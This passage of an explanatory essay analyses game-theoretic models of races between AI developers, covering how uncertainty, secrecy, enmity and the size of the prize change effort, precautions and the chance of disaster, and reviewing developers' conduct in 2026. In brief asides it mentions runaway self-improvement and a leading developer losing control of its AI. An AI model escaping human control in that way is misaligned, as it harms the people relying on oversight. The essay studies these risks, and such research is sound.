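| λ is equally likely to be 2 or zero | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| The finish line is somewhere within a known range | 0.67 | 1.15 |

Uncertainty slows the race if failure makes the firms doubt that they can succeed, and speeds it up if failure rules out places where the finish could be. The equality at the start isn't exact if costs rise more steeply, but in the earlier example, where the race might need one breakthrough or two, the difference was only about 1%, much smaller than the effects of news.

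### Why uncertainty might make developers race harder

A developer that pauses now might be stopping one step short of self-improvement, because nobody can rule out that the next model will cross the threshold. But the chance of success has to be high enough to justify the cost of that model. If the prize were $1 trillion and the next model cost $20 billion, a 1% chance would be worth half the cost, and a 5% chance would be worth two and a half times the cost. A developer might reasonably go ahead at lower odds if it was confident of an upper limit on the work required, or if customers would pay for the model anyway.

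A small lead might also be decisive. If the first developer to cross the threshold pulls away too fast for anyone to catch, finishing a month late could be as bad as finishing ten years late. This requires the winner to keep control of its system and stop others from copying or stealing it. Even then, the prospect of a decisive lead intensifies the race only between developers that are nearly level, or think they might be. In the earlier race with a one-month head start, the follower stayed out because it knew it was behind.

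Finally, a rival may be secretly close to self-improvement. The three-breakthrough race can show roughly how this possibility affects a firm's effort if we replace a rival that certainly has two breakthroughs left with one that is equally likely to have one or three left, and average the firm's efforts for the two cases. A firm with one breakthrough left would raise its effort from 0.47 to about 0.54. A firm with two left would lower it from 0.35 to about 0.29, and a firm with three left would hardly change it. This average ignores what the firms would learn about each other during the race. So secrecy gives a developer a reason to hurry mainly if it thinks it is close to self-improvement itself.

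In the late 1950s, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in building intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses this as an example of a race that secrecy made worse. By 1961, the United States had 40 missiles to the Soviets' 4 and knew that its estimates had been wrong, but it went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Fear of a hidden lead may have started the build-up, but it can't explain most of it.

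### Why uncertainty might slow them down

A developer that doubts the threshold exists should become more pessimistic with each result it counts as a failure, like the laboratories that weren't sure their drug was possible. A drug trial fails on a particular day, but an AI developer that misses the threshold still has a better model to sell, so it may not count this as a failure. If its progress is also speeding up, as METR found at Anthropic, a year without crossing the threshold may make it more optimistic.

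Followers may drop out, which gives the leader less reason to hurry. They are less likely to drop out when leads are secret, because a lead they can't see won't discourage them. A follower that earns enough from its existing models may also stay in the race without expecting to win.

Waiting can be valuable too. Suppose a developer can invest $100 billion in a system that is equally likely to be worth $300 billion or nothing. If it invests now, its expected profit is $50 billion. If it can learn the system's value by waiting a year, it will invest only in the good case, and its expected profit is $100 billion a year from now, or $90 billion today if money a year away is worth 10% less. It should wait unless a rival has more than a 44% chance of taking the prize in the meantime. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) describes a model by Weeds in which the competitors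 may all hold back until the prospects are clearer. This assumes that the developer will learn something by waiting. If the only way to find out is to build the system, waiting helps only if someone else builds it first and shares the loss or the credit.

Developers that don't know how dangerous the threshold is may also want to stop and find out. As in the earlier examples, this works only if their rivals stop too and researchers can study the danger without moving closer to the threshold.

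### Does ignorance make competitors more careful?

A competitor can also race harder by taking fewer precautions, and several models of AI races are about this choice. An early one, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), gives each team a random level of capability. Each team chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. If the winner's precautions are 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster, in which case everyone gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. If $e$ is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

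Suppose there are $n$ teams, capabilities are spread evenly between zero and $\mu$, and no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Each has a $1/n$ chance of winning. If a team with precautions $s$ cuts them by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more than losing. But the cut also adds $\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster in the $1/n$ of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

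$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or complete precautions if this is more than 1. Teams that know only their own capability take more precautions the more capable they are. If everyone knows everything, the winner's precautions depend on its lead over the second team. With two teams, the chance of disaster is:

| Spread of capabilities, μ | Enmity, e | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
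|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The teams are always safest when they know nothing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that AI developers are close to this position, because they know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. If so, not knowing how close the threshold is should make them more careful.

I think this comparison is doubtful, because there are two things a developer could be ignorant of.

 

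A developer may know that it has more chips and better researchers than its rivals without knowing how hard AI is to develop. If they all face the same difficulty, it knows that it is ahead but not how far it has to go. In the model, ignorance matters because no team knows whether it is ahead. The distance to the finish has no effect because some team always wins immediately.

Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to this model, with two states as the competitors. If their capabilities minus precautions are $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first state wins with probability

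$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1} + e^{mk_2}}$$

where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and $m$ is the *decisiveness* of the race. Suppose one state leads by a tenth of what it could gain by dropping every precaution. It wins 52% of the time if $m$ is 1, 65% if $m$ is 6 and 99% if $m$ is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which any lead is certain to win.

Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability. The effect of also knowing the rival's capability depends on decisiveness. States can take more care when they find they are far apart, but they cut corners on safety to get ahead when they find they are level. In the paper's numerical example, knowing both capabilities makes a disaster more likely only if $m$ is above about 6.

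More decisive races are usually more dangerous, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be less decisive when nobody knows what will work. They give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the US government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it greatly increased its spending. This fits the idea that uncertainty slows a race and learning that the goal is close speeds it up. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which made the bomb more valuable.

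### When followers gamble

Competitors in these models choose their precautions once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead lets states wait until they understand a technology better. At any time, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker but safer one, or wait. Each state's knowledge grows randomly, and each can see how much the other knows.

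A follower usually waits if it is far behind or only moderately hostile to the leader. If it is very hostile and fairly close, it may gamble on deploying an unsafe version. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits, and losing is $e$ times as bad for it as a disaster. If deploying now gives it a 40% chance of winning and a 20% chance of causing a disaster, the gamble is worthwhile when $e$ is above one-third. If it has only a 10% chance of winning, $e$ has to be above two-thirds.

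A hostile race can therefore become safer when the follower catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that states that can see each other take the most risks when they are level. The ability to wait probably explains much of the difference. Level rivals may both have time to learn to use the technology safely, but a follower may not get another chance.

Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the overall danger. In one of their examples, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Just above 17%, the follower can be content to wait, and the overall danger falls. News that self-improvement is less dangerous than developers feared could therefore have much the same effect as news that it is close.

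These results are compatible with Gan's finding that complete openness would slow AI laboratories down, because the two involve different kinds of openness. Gan's laboratories give one another their discoveries, so none can pull ahead, while Emery-Xu and colleagues' states learn each other's positions but keep their leads. The difference matters for proposals to make AI development more transparent. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, and others, which calls for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown". Kokotajlo wants companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Rivals would then learn methods as well as positions, which is closer to Gan's kind of openness. Publishing only test scores would be closer to Emery-Xu and colleagues' kind, and could make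 a close race worse.

### Racing at an expected loss

Tan studies a developer that must decide whether to deploy a powerful AI before its rival does. The AI is worth $V$ and costs $I$ to deploy. It is safe with probability $\pi$, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each side $D$. If the winner takes everything, the two sides expect

$$\text{Leader: } \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I \qquad \text{Follower: } -(1-\pi)D$$

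The disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever $\pi V$ is greater than $I$, however severe the disaster would be.

Suppose the AI is worth 5, costs 1 to deploy and has an 80% chance of being safe, and each side would lose 20 in a disaster. The leader expects to lose 1 and the follower expects to lose 4, so each side would rather lead, even at a loss. Tan calls the range of AI values for which this happens the *suicide region*, which here runs from 1.25 to 6.25. If each side would lose 40 in a disaster, the region extends to 11.25, so a worse disaster makes racing at a loss possible for a wider range of values.

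This argument takes it for granted that the rival will deploy if the developer doesn't. Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way. But suppose the developer thinks that its rival might hold back, in which case neither side would gain or lose anything. The decision then depends on how likely the rival is to deploy:

| Cost of a disaster to each side | Expected profit from deploying | Deploying is better if the rival's chance of deploying is above |
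|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1 | 25% |
| 40 | −5 | 63% |
| 100 | −17 | 85% |

The prospect of a worse disaster does deter a developer that has some hope that its rival will hold back. Tan's result is the extreme case in which the developer has no such hope.

Secrecy forces a developer to guess how likely its rival is to deploy. Tan argues that this uncertainty is a main cause of the urgency, and that reliable monitoring would let developers slow down while their rivals were far from ready. If monitoring showed that a rival was nearly ready, a developer might rush out an unsafe system first.

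Developers who think their rivals are careless have more reason to go first. If the rival's AI had only a 70% chance of being safe, the loss from following would be 6 instead of 4, and the 25% in the table would fall to 17%. Tan also predicts that a limited AI accident would not slow the race, because it would only change the developers' estimate of $D$. But in the example above, an accident could slow the race if it also convinced each developer that the other was likely to stop.

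*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that firms may race toward AGI at an expected loss, but only when the market is above a critical size. Below that size, reaching AGI has a positive expected payoff for them. Firms in this model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Giving each firm more resources also always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes catastrophe more likely depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Tan's result is supposed to hold for any number of competitors, so the two models disagree about whether having fewer developers would help.

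### Is winning worth as much as developers think?

Most arguments for racing assume that the winner gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt this in *Against racing to AGI*, which is mainly about states such as the United States and China. In their view, a state might have to be many steps ahead in AI to dominate another, and a rival could stay closer than that by stealing the leader's models, training its own models on their outputs or sabotaging data centers. Runaway self-improvement might create a larger gap, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI.

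If developers came to believe this, they should race less hard. In the two-firm race, halving the prize reduces each firm's effort from 0.70 to 0.36.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the argument as a game. They first give the payoffs as supporters of racing see them, then lower the value of racing to allow for the danger and the doubtful prize:

| One side's choice | Payoff if the other side holds back | Payoff if the other side races |
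|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, according to supporters | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after both corrections | 3 | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with the corrected payoffs, racing is as good as holding back if the other side holds back and better if the other side races, so it is never the worse choice. They warn readers not to rely on the exact numbers, but the tie matters because holding back can be the better choice only if holding back together is better than racing alone. They argue that cooperation has its own benefits, such as joint safety research, which could break the tie. If racing alone were worth 2.5, for example, a side should hold back as long as it thought the other had less than a one-in-three chance of racing.

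Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state can influence this chance, because racing gives others a reason to race. They thought in 2025 that states were not yet in a race to AGI, partly because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI and researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries. This judgment about states applies less to companies that compete for customers.

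### What developers did in 2026

Developers sent mixed signals in 2026. Hassabis said he would probably support a universal pause, but the companies that signed the White House Accord accepted no limit on their speed, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept automating their own research.

This conduct is compatible with almost any answer to the question. A company risks little by saying it would join a universal pause if nobody expects one, and a leading company might want a pause because it would preserve its lead. Faster progress could be a response to news that the threshold is close, but it could also come from better research tools or customers' demand for better models. Nobody can observe how the same companies would have behaved if they had known exactly how far away the threshold was.

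A better test would need an event that changed how sure developers were about when they would reach the threshold without changing the date they expected on average. METR's November 2026 report does not qualify, because it also suggested that AI research was speeding up. Researchers could instead compare developers whose private forecasts had the same average but different ranges, provided the developers had similar resources and similar amounts to gain. The forecasts would have to predate each spending decision, since a company that has already bought the chips has a reason to say the threshold is near.
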